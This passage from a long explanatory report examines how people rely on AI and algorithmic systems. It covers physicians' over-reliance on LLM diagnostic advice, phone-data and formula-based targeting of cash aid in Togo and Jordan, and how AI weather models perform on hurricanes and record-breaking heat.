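Everyone in this trial worked with AI, so it measures the effect of AI errors, not whether physicians would be better off without the model. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using only conventional resources, even though the model made mistakes of its own. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The benefit may depend on training, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence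 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They again planted errors in three of six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light rating each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher. This light warned physicians about the AI's work, whereas the one in Kenya warned clinicians about their own.

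Three other language models produced the ratings. They were well suited to detecting an error that a researcher had inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes if they tend to make the same ones.

### Which way people err

The studies differ in who forms a judgement first and in what it takes to ignore the advice.

| | Kenya, AI Consult | Nigeria | Pakistan, first error trial |
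|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | The clinician, one part of the record at a time | The health worker, with a complete plan | The physician or the AI, as the physician prefers |
| When advice appears | Seconds after each part | After the whole plan | When the physician consults it |
| Cost of ignoring it | None for yellow; a click for red, and a worse ranking during the coaching | None | Working out the case unaided |
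| Cost of following it | Changing the record, and perhaps examining the patient again | Revising the plan | Very little |

A busy clinician in Kenya who does nothing keeps their own decision and so does not benefit from good advice. Physicians in Pakistan can save effort by taking the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation of over-reliance. However, no experiment has given the same clinicians both designs, and errors were far more common in the Pakistani trial than in Kenya.

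The Nigerian results are also a reason not to expect too much from having health workers commit to a plan before they see feedback. The health workers there did this and then followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation were indistinguishable from those of physicians working without it. This suggests that the physicians were not copying from the chatbot, but the notes would look the same if they had ignored it altogether.

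### What to compare the AI with

The physicians in the same 2024 review found harmful advice in 8% of consultations and safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model started from notes that a person had already made. But an error rate means little unless it is compared with the care patients would otherwise have received.

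Language models now outscore local clinicians on written cases. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* that models scored higher on every measure, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, at less than a 500th of the cost per response. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but remained ahead. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports consistent results from Kenya. Real consultations are harder for a model because its advice depends on what the clinician noticed. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms a doctor had recorded, but its feedback improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors', which suggests that poor notes were only part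 of the problem.

The GPT-4o results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. OpenAI says that performance on HealthBench, its test of health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Better models should give less harmful advice and miss fewer problems. But better models alone will not solve the problem in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians fully followed fewer than 20% of the red alerts even though more than 90% of the alerts were sound.

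For a clinic with clinical officers but no doctor, the useful comparison is between the same officers with and without the tool. The model costs about four cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, not counting the records system or the coaching. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the middle of Agweyu and colleagues' estimates, each costs $8 to prevent. If it prevents none, the clinic still gets better notes for $40 per 1,000 patients. With no sign of serious harm so far, using the tool while continuing to measure its effects is a reasonable bet.

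Longer visits could be the larger drawback. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI and 13.0 without it, which means a longer wait for other patients. The later trial found almost no difference, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

A health ministry has a wider choice because it helps decide whether the clinic has a doctor at all. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which posting one more doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' outcomes. No trial of AI Consult has yet shown such an improvement. Giving up the tool would save too little to hire many doctors, so a ministry has little reason to choose one over the other. But a cheap tool could make an empty post look acceptable. How long people should go without a doctor because they live in a poor district is a value judgement, and comparing the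 AI only with today's understaffed clinic assumes an answer.

None of these trials tested a model on patients who could not reach a clinician. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that AI may matter most in widening access to care. Even a fallible chatbot could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise stay at home, but its mistaken reassurance could be fatal for someone who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital, with no clinician there to catch the error.

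## Choosing who receives cash aid in Togo and Jordan

In the Kenyan clinics, a person made the final decision and could ignore the software. Cash aid programmes often delegate the decision, using a score to determine who gets money unless somebody appeals.

Governments and charities target aid because they rarely have enough money to help everyone. The rural phase of Togo's pandemic programme had about $4 million for 154,238 registered people. An equal split would have given each person $26, while paying only the poorest 29% would have given each recipient almost $90. But a government must first know who the poorest are. Most rich countries can check recent income records. Elsewhere, as *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains, central governments often lack recent, reliable data on how each family lives. They instead use proxies for need,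 such as where people live, what work they do or whether they own a car.

Any proxy for poverty leads to two kinds of mistake: exclusion errors, where a poor person is left out, and inclusion errors, where someone who isn't poor is paid. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor people, the two errors are equally common, because each place that goes to a better-off person is one that a poor person doesn't get.

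### Satellite images and phone records in Togo

Togo launched its programme, Novissi, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. Novissi first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom the government identified from occupations in the voter register. To reach the rural poor, it then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they helped to design:

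1. Machine-learning models had already estimated the wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged these estimates to rank the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government chose the poorest 100.
2. In September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons. A formula estimated each person's daily consumption from answers about their household and possessions.
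3. The researchers matched the answers to phone records, which they had turned into roughly a thousand measures of behaviour, such as how many people someone called, which phone masts they used and how much mobile money they received.
4. A model learned which patterns went with poverty, then estimated the wealth of every subscriber.
5. People with a voter card from one of the 100 cantons registered by phone. Those with the lowest estimates received about $10 every two weeks as mobile money.

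The model was partly a more detailed poverty map, because much of its prediction came from location. Measures of where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with survey-based estimates of consumption, compared with 0.41 for all the measures together.

### How many poor people the method missed

Aiken and colleagues simulated using different rules to pay the poorest 29% of people in the rural programme and in a hypothetical nationwide one. The table gives the share of those people each rule would have missed.

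| Rule | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
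| Formula based on a household survey | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, phone records reduced exclusion errors by 13% compared with choosing the poorest prefectures and by 21% compared with choosing the poorest cantons. The review *Poverty Mapping (2026)* gives the range for the rural programme as 4–21%, but the 4% comes from the nationwide simulation. Nationwide, the algorithm made 9–35% more exclusion errors than the last three rules, but those rules would need an up-to-date register of households, which Togo did not have. The survey formula's 37% is probably too favourable, because Aiken and colleagues tested the formula when it was freshly calibrated, and such formulas become less accurate with age.

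The rural result is less certain than it looks because the phone survey didn't measure consumption. "Poor" there means poor according to the formula in step 2, which explains about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. A version built for rural areas explains only 17%. The rural column therefore shows how well one proxy agrees with another. The nationwide column uses measured consumption, and there the algorithm's advantage was small, and paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group, did slightly better than the algorithm.

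Both columns also leave out people without phones. In rural Togo in 2018–19, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. Among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but that comparison doesn't cover women without phones. Several people could register through one handset, but each needed their own SIM card.

Even people with phones could miss out on aid before the algorithm ranked them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, 72% of those succeeded, and the algorithm identified 47% of the poor. If these steps were independent, about 14% of poor people with a phone and a voter card would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). A perfect algorithm would have raised that only to 29%.

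Research since then supports the method for emergencies more than for permanent use. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records in Afghanistan identified the poorest households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the Togo model predicted better in some regions than in others. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the right people fell by 10–14%, which would cancel most of the gain over choosing recipients by area.

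The method also reduces people's privacy somewhat. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy (2024)*, records like those used for Novissi typically include whom a person called, when, for how long and through which mast. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and asked survey participants for consent, but the model scored millions of subscribers who were not in the survey.

### Jordan's 57 indicators

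Jordan had much better records. Its National Aid Fund launched the Takaful programme in 2019 with support from the World Bank, and in 2022 merged it into what is now called the Unified Cash Transfer. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the Fund first removes households that don't meet basic conditions, such as being headed by a Jordanian citizen. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators of income and wealth, which cover housing, health, education, possessions, family size and location. The data come from an application form and a register linked to 37 government agencies.

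Janz and Nimeh (2025) explain the calculation in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*. A formula fitted to a 2017–18 household survey predicts each household's monthly income. The Fund takes the higher of that prediction and the household's reported income, then divides it by the number of people in the household. Households at or below 119.2 dinars per person (about $168) qualify unless one of eleven filters removes them. The Fund set the cut-off according to what the programme could afford. The formula is a conventional statistical one, much simpler than the model in Togo, but it raises the same questions about delegation.

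Taking the higher figure guards against people who hide income. But an overestimate counts against a family, while an underestimate doesn't help one that has reported its income honestly. Suppose a family of five has 500 dinars a month, or 100 per person, and says so. If the formula predicts 650, the family's figure becomes 130 per person and it gets nothing.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, including 36 who had applied to Takaful for themselves or their families. Many described possessions that made them look richer than they were. In Burbaita, a poor southern village, Mariam's family used its car to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The family lost its payments in 2022, and Mariam blamed the car. A car less than five years old disqualifies a family, and an older one lowers its chances. A local activist said that six or seven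 neighbours had registered their cars in his name so that they could apply. Car ownership can become a less reliable measure of wealth once people know it is being used.

High electricity use also counts against a family, although poor families may live in badly insulated flats and own old appliances. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses because the application website rejected forms in which expenses exceeded income. One of them, a father of four who had lost his job, entered a made-up income of 300 dinars. That is only 50 dinars per person for a family of six, which would not have put him over the cut-off by itself but could have made the family look less poor than it was.

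The clearest case concerns Jordanian women married to foreigners. The law does not let them pass their nationality to their husbands and children, and the formula counts only Jordanians. Human Rights Watch describes a woman it calls Fatima, who had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars. Shared among six people, that is 50 dinars each, but the formula counts only Fatima and so puts her income per person at 300, far above the cut-off. Better data would not correct this, because the rule worked as its designers intended. Their definition of household size included a value judgement about whether a foreign child's hunger counts.

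These interviews don't show how often the ranking goes wrong. Human Rights Watch did not choose a random sample, and applicants were often guessing why the Fund had rejected them. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect ranking would have turned away more than 280,000.

Appealing a decision was hard. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on Takaful, or about 934 appeals per employee. In a 2020 survey, 75% of applicants did not know they had a right to complain about registration. Fatima appealed online, and the Fund upheld its decision without explaining it.

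The Fund replied that only a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars excludes a family by itself, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It said it allows expenses up to about 20% above income, a limit it introduced because many applicants had claimed high expenses and no income. It said it had responded to 98% of grievances. It would not publish the indicators or their weights, which it called internal and "constantly changing".

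The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. In a factsheet, it estimates that the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. It also says that applicants can see their score and why they were excluded, which does not match Fatima's experience. The poverty estimate is a good argument for giving people cash, but it does not show that this formula chooses recipients better than another would.

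Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, rising to more than 2% of national income by 2035. Jordan spent 240 million dinars on the Fund's cash transfers in 2023. Age is also a proxy for need, and a child benefit does nothing for a destitute couple without children. But anyone can check a birth certificate, and nobody has to guess how poor a family is from whether it owns a car.

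Janz and Nimeh report that the Fund was revising its formula in the summer of 2024, and their paper sets out the model and filters that the Fund had refused to disclose. They recommend dropping the rule that takes the higher income and using fewer filters, partly to make the ranking fairer. Zawya reports that 248,912 households received monthly cash support in 2025 and that the Fund says it fully addressed all complaints. That could mean it answered every complaint without changing many decisions.

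### Equal accuracy, different people

A hypothetical district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and enough aid money for 200. Of the poor households, 80 are village families with an old car and 120 are tenants in badly insulated city flats. One rule for choosing recipients counts car ownership heavily against applicants, and the other does the same with high electricity use.

| | Car rule | Electricity rule |
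|---|---|---|
| Poor village families paid | 20 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Poor city tenants paid | 100 of 120 | 50 of 120 |
| Exclusion errors | 80 | 80 |
| Inclusion errors | 80 | 80 |
| Households classified correctly | 84% | 84% |

Both rules pay 120 poor households and 80 that are not poor. The car rule misses three-quarters of the poor villagers, while the electricity rule misses more than half of the poor tenants. A third rule could be just as accurate and miss 40% of each group (32 villagers and 48 tenants). Someone has to decide whether to spread the errors evenly, protect the group with fewer other sources of help, or favour the rule that is easier to explain.

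Measuring accuracy also gives every missed poor household the same weight, whether the family is one dinar below the poverty line or has nothing to eat. A ministry could reasonably prefer a rule that makes a few more errors but rarely misses families with nothing to eat.

### Working out what a rule values

If the choice between rules depends on values, it helps to know which values each rule implies. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to infer them. A programme may rank one family above another because that family will benefit more, or because the programme gives more weight to that family's welfare. The ranking alone isn't enough to distinguish these reasons, but researchers can separate them by estimating how much each family benefits.

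In their model, the value of helping a household is

*w* × (*b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + … + *a*).

Here each *g* is the household's gain on one outcome, such as health or schooling, and each *b* is the value of that outcome under the policy. The term *a* is the value of receiving the programme regardless of its effects, and *w* is the weight on that kind of household. The researchers first estimate the gains, ideally from a randomised trial. They then search for the values of *w* and *b* that best reproduce the programme's ranking.

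With one outcome and no fixed value *a*, if a transfer improves one family's welfare by 10 units and another's by 5, a rule that ranks them equally gives the second family twice the weight of the first. A rule that ranks the second family higher gives it more than twice the weight.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to Progresa, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and ranked households by a poverty score. Mexico had introduced it in randomly chosen villages first, so the researchers could estimate its effects on consumption, children's health and school attendance. The score put indigenous households about 60% higher in the ranking than otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption. After allowing for these larger gains, the ranking implied about 16% less weight on their welfare than on that of other households.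 It also implied extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, and a higher value on consumption than the families themselves placed on it.

The researchers also asked 429 Mexican residents in 2023 whom such a programme should help. Their answers were broadly similar to the values in the ranking, though VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) reports one difference, which is that residents favoured indigenous households. The choice of outcome mattered even more. A government that cared only about school attendance should have put richer households first, because the programme improved attendance more in those households, while one that cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first.

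The results depend on what the analysts include, because Björkegren and colleagues assume that the policy gives no weight to any outcome left out of the analysis. They also assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives that household. The inferred values may also differ from what officials intended, since they may have been wrong about who would benefit. In that case the method is still useful, because it gives officials a reason to change the rule.

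This is good evidence for the reply that a formula can expose value judgements that officials' discretion hides. A formula ranks every household in the same way, and critics can test it on families that have never applied. They can't test an official's favouritism towards relatives in this way. But the method needs only a list of who received help and estimates of who gained, so it could also reveal patterns in officials' decisions if they kept good records. In either case, critics need access to the data. In 2023, critics of Takaful could do little with its formula because the weights were secret.

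### Whose judgement the scores replaced

In Togo, the algorithm displaced very little human judgement about individuals, because the realistic alternatives were other rules, most of which missed more of the rural poor. The government made a value judgement when it set the aim of reaching the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons. Novissi's first phase had tried to help people who lost work in the lockdown, who were not necessarily the poorest. Aiken and colleagues note that a model could instead target people whose consumption had fallen furthest. Either aim is defensible, and officials could not use the phone records to decide between them.

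The main weakness of the Togolese method is that people would struggle to challenge its decisions. Hardly anyone could show that a thousand measures of their calling habits gave a misleading picture, whereas a family can show that it sold its car. This is tolerable for a few months of emergency payments when the alternative is a cruder rule or no payment. It would be much harder to defend in a permanent programme, and the researchers present the method as a supplement to traditional ones.

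Jordan's formula displaced more human judgement than Togo's. The World Bank says the platform "eliminates human decision" in calculating the score, and presents this as a guarantee of objectivity. People chose the indicators, their weights and whose children to count, but they made those choices once, for everybody. This has the benefit of limiting an official's power to favour friends. But it did not make people trust the result. Nine of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed thought connections influenced who was chosen, though the organisation could not verify this. The human judgement that remained was not always better. During a video inspection, an interviewer asked one couple to show "something messy" as proof that they were poor.

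Jordan kept a right of appeal, but the World Bank describes it as a way for applicants to complain that their data are wrong. Mariam could use it if the register listed a car she had sold. It would help her much less if the record were correct and she objected that a car for fetching water is not a sign of wealth. Because that objection is to the rule, it needs a public process in which people can argue about how much each factor should count. UNICEF reports that more than 900 people took part in consultations on Jordan's new social protection strategy. Those consultations could provide such a process if the formula were open to discussion.

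Janz and Nimeh also note that officials visit households that qualify to verify their information, but often do not visit those that fail. Officials may catch mistakes that help an applicant but miss those that hurt one until the family appeals. About 2.5% of households that qualified by rank received no payment, and 1.3% of those that did not qualify were paid, but these figures measure only how closely the Fund followed its ranking. The Fund would have to visit a random sample of the households it rejects to learn how many poor families the ranking itself misses.

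## AI weather forecasts, hurricanes and record-breaking heat

Weather forecasters soon see whether a forecast was right, whereas Jordan's officials may never learn how many poor families their formula missed. Forecasters can therefore find out how far to trust AI, both on ordinary days and during record heat or the strongest hurricanes.

### How physics-based and AI models work

A physics-based weather model starts from a snapshot of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. This takes hours on a supercomputer. An AI model starts from a similar snapshot but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather, and can produce a forecast in minutes. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports an estimate by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that the AI version of its global model needs 0.3% of the computing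 resources of the physics-based version.

AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining observations with its own physics model. Most also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of current conditions, although developers have begun to build models that work directly from observations.

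Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small measurement errors grow as a forecast looks further ahead. A single forecast gives one outcome, such as 38°C on Thursday, without showing this uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 members exceed 40°C, forecasters can put the chance of such heat at 20%. That figure is trustworthy only if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a 20% chance of heat above 40°C, such heat occurs about 20% of the time. AI can run large ensembles with little computing power. Google DeepMind's hurricane model offered up to 1,000 members in 2026, compared with 50 a year earlier.

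### Snellman's warning

Forecasters worried about relying on computers long before AI. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters stop practising meteorology and pass on whatever the computer produces. He was describing both complacency and deskilling, six years before Bainbridge's paper.

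Later research suggests that it matters how forecasters use computer forecasts. The psychologists Pliske, Crandall and Klein interviewed American forecasters for *Competence in Weather Forecasting* (2004). The most skilled tended to form their own picture from the observations before looking at the computer's forecast, while less engaged forecasters started with the computer's forecast. Interviews cannot show whether this habit made people skilled or whether skilled people preferred to work that way.

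In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured how much human forecasters improve on computer forecasts. Forecasters at this American centre improved on two US models' next-day forecasts of heavy rain by 20–40%, and on the European model's by 5–15%. Their large changes to the computer's temperature forecasts generally helped, but they failed to beat the best statistically corrected ensemble at predicting maximum temperatures several days ahead. Forecasters who add a lot to a crude model may therefore add little to a good one, so they have to keep checking how good their model is.

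### DeepMind's model at the National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its maximum sustained wind speed). Its forecasters compare many models and issue an official forecast every six hours for up to five days ahead. In 2025 they began using AI models in real time, including one that Google DeepMind developed with the Center.

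Accounts of how it performed that year differ. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. Local 10, a Florida television station, reported that DeepMind had beaten the official forecast at nearly every lead time for track and at most lead times for intensity. The Center's own figures, published in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), do not fully support either account. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and average intensity errors in knots.

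| 2025 season | Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | Official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| | DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track | Official | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| | DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity | Official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| | DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | Official | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
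| | DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

The Center scores forecasts at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. DeepMind's model had the lower track error at seven of them in the Atlantic and six in the eastern Pacific. For intensity, it had the lower error at only three in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific. Small differences mean little because the samples are limited. The five-day Atlantic averages, for example, come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, and DeepMind's model was not available for the season's first two storms.

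The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's output before issuing their own forecasts, so this was not a contest between people and AI. Copying that output would have improved their track forecasts on average but made their eastern Pacific intensity forecasts worse. They had good reason not to copy it in 2025, when the model had no record in real use.

That reason is weaker now. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents preliminary figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track errors were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases was more accurate than either.

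Part of the gap in track error is deliberate, though it looks like under-reliance. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, so the Center's forecasters prefer to adjust theirs gradually until they are sure a shift is real. They accept some loss of accuracy to give officials planning an evacuation a steadier forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest track error overall, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official one. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

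Deciding how much accuracy to give up for steadier forecasts is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much a reversed evacuation order harms a town. It is also partly a factual question, which forecasters could study by automatically smoothing DeepMind's successive forecasts and checking whether the result is both steadier and more accurate than the official forecast.

AI had a clearer advantage in forecasting Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida panhandle in October 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. But this was one storm, and NOAA's *Hurricane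 season wrap-up* (2026) lists no other Atlantic hurricane that year.

### Weather unlike anything in the training data

An AI weather model could be accurate on average and still fail on the worst storms. Mukunda's *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather* describes a 2025 experiment, published in the journal PNAS, by Pedram Hassanzadeh's team at the University of Chicago. The team removed all Category 3, 4 and 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model. When they then gave the model the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, it always predicted a Category 2.

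*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* also reports a test in which the team removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin. The model still had some skill at predicting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Mukunda's conclusion that AI models are "awful at extrapolation beyond the known" is therefore broader than this result supports, because a storm can be unprecedented for Florida and still resemble one near the Philippines that was in the training data.

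A model can also fail on strong storms that are in its training data. The European Centre's AI model tracked hurricanes well in 2025 but had no skill at predicting their intensity. Local 10 attributes this largely to ERA5, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's full strength. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding historical records of hurricane winds to its training data. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut its model's intensity errors to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

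Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI on thousands of real records instead of a few storms. They took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, then looked for later values beyond those limits. They found 162,751 heat records set in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately, so one heatwave could account for thousands. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics model.

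The AI models mostly did better than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advised against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses.

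### Why a forecast of the average understates extremes

The AI models in that study each gave a single forecast. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. The developers of Pangu-Weather and FuXi used absolute error, which rewards predicting the middle outcome and can hide extremes in a similar way. If a day has five equally likely maximum temperatures of 36, 37, 38, 39 and 43°C, the average is 38.6°C. A perfect forecast of that average gives no hint of the 20% chance of breaking a local record of 41°C. If researchers later examine only the days that reached 43°C, they will find the forecast 4.4°C too low every time. Choosing days with even more extreme temperatures would make the error look larger, so a growing shortfall does not prove that the model has a cap.

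Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting record days could distort the results, so they added other checks, such as comparing the models on cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record. HRES still performed better in these checks.

Predicting the average also cannot fully explain why HRES did better. If HRES produced one of the five temperatures at random, its forecasts on the 43°C days would still average 38.6°C. It would sometimes predict the record, but its typical error would be larger than if it always predicted the average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRES forecasts were warmer than the average of the European Centre's physics ensemble for more than 80% of records. A randomly chosen member would be warmer than that average only about half the time. Either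 the HRES forecasts contained real information about the coming heat, or the ensemble tended to run too cool.

The choice of reference data provides another explanation. Researchers don't have a thermometer in every grid cell, so they compare forecasts with a reconstruction such as ERA5, or with the snapshot from which HRES starts. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES snapshots, but only 317,268 appeared in both. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used a coarser grid to revisit the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but HRES did best when measured against its own snapshots. HRES predicted the strength of wind records better with either reference.

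Single forecasts can also be useful even when their raw numbers are wrong. A model that always predicts 36°C before a 40°C day is useful to anyone who knows about the bias. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi usually gave more information about extremes than HRES, including at record thresholds. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same data they tested it on, so forecasters might gain less from it in practice.

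### Testing AI ensembles on records

An ensemble makes the dispute easier to settle, because it can give a record a 20% chance without predicting that one will occur. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on 2022 land temperatures: DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, and WeatherGen, a version of its earlier GenCast. They counted how often a heat record was hotter than every member of an ensemble, meaning the ensemble had given it no chance.

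| Ensemble | Heat records above every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|
| European Centre's physics ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

The physics ensemble did badly mainly because its members were too similar and often too cool. In July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every member's forecast, even 12 hours ahead. A simple statistical correction removed most of this disadvantage, so the table is not evidence that physics itself fails in extreme heat. But the AI ensembles remained ahead on a score that also penalises false alarms. Three days before a possible record, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble, and the corrected ensemble scored 14% better.

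These miss rates probably understate how often AI misses records, because Wessel and colleagues measured them against the HRES snapshots, which WeatherNext 2 had also learned from. When they repeated the test with readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records completely, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics ensemble. AI still did better, but a city that relied on it would have had no warning of about half the records at its weather station.

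Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including records broken by a wide margin. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records. Their advantage generally grew with the margin, whereas a cap on AI forecasts would be expected to shrink it. Ten days ahead, they scored only 2–10% better across all new heat records, but 26–46% better on those broken by the widest margin tested.

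The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 16–19%, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, two of those three also did slightly worse than the physics ensemble.

A better score does not always mean fewer missed disasters. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score for forecasting heat records two days ahead came from places and times where no record was broken, because it gave fewer false alarms. Where records were broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. A city tired of needless heat alerts would welcome that trade, but a hospital worried about being unprepared might not. Evidence on the most exceptional heat is also limited, with only 28 cases in that group.

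The two papers are good evidence against the general claim that AI cannot forecast record-breaking heat. But both cover only 2022, and their results do not extend to hurricanes or extreme rain. The European Centre has also improved its physics ensemble since 2022.

### From a probability to a heat warning

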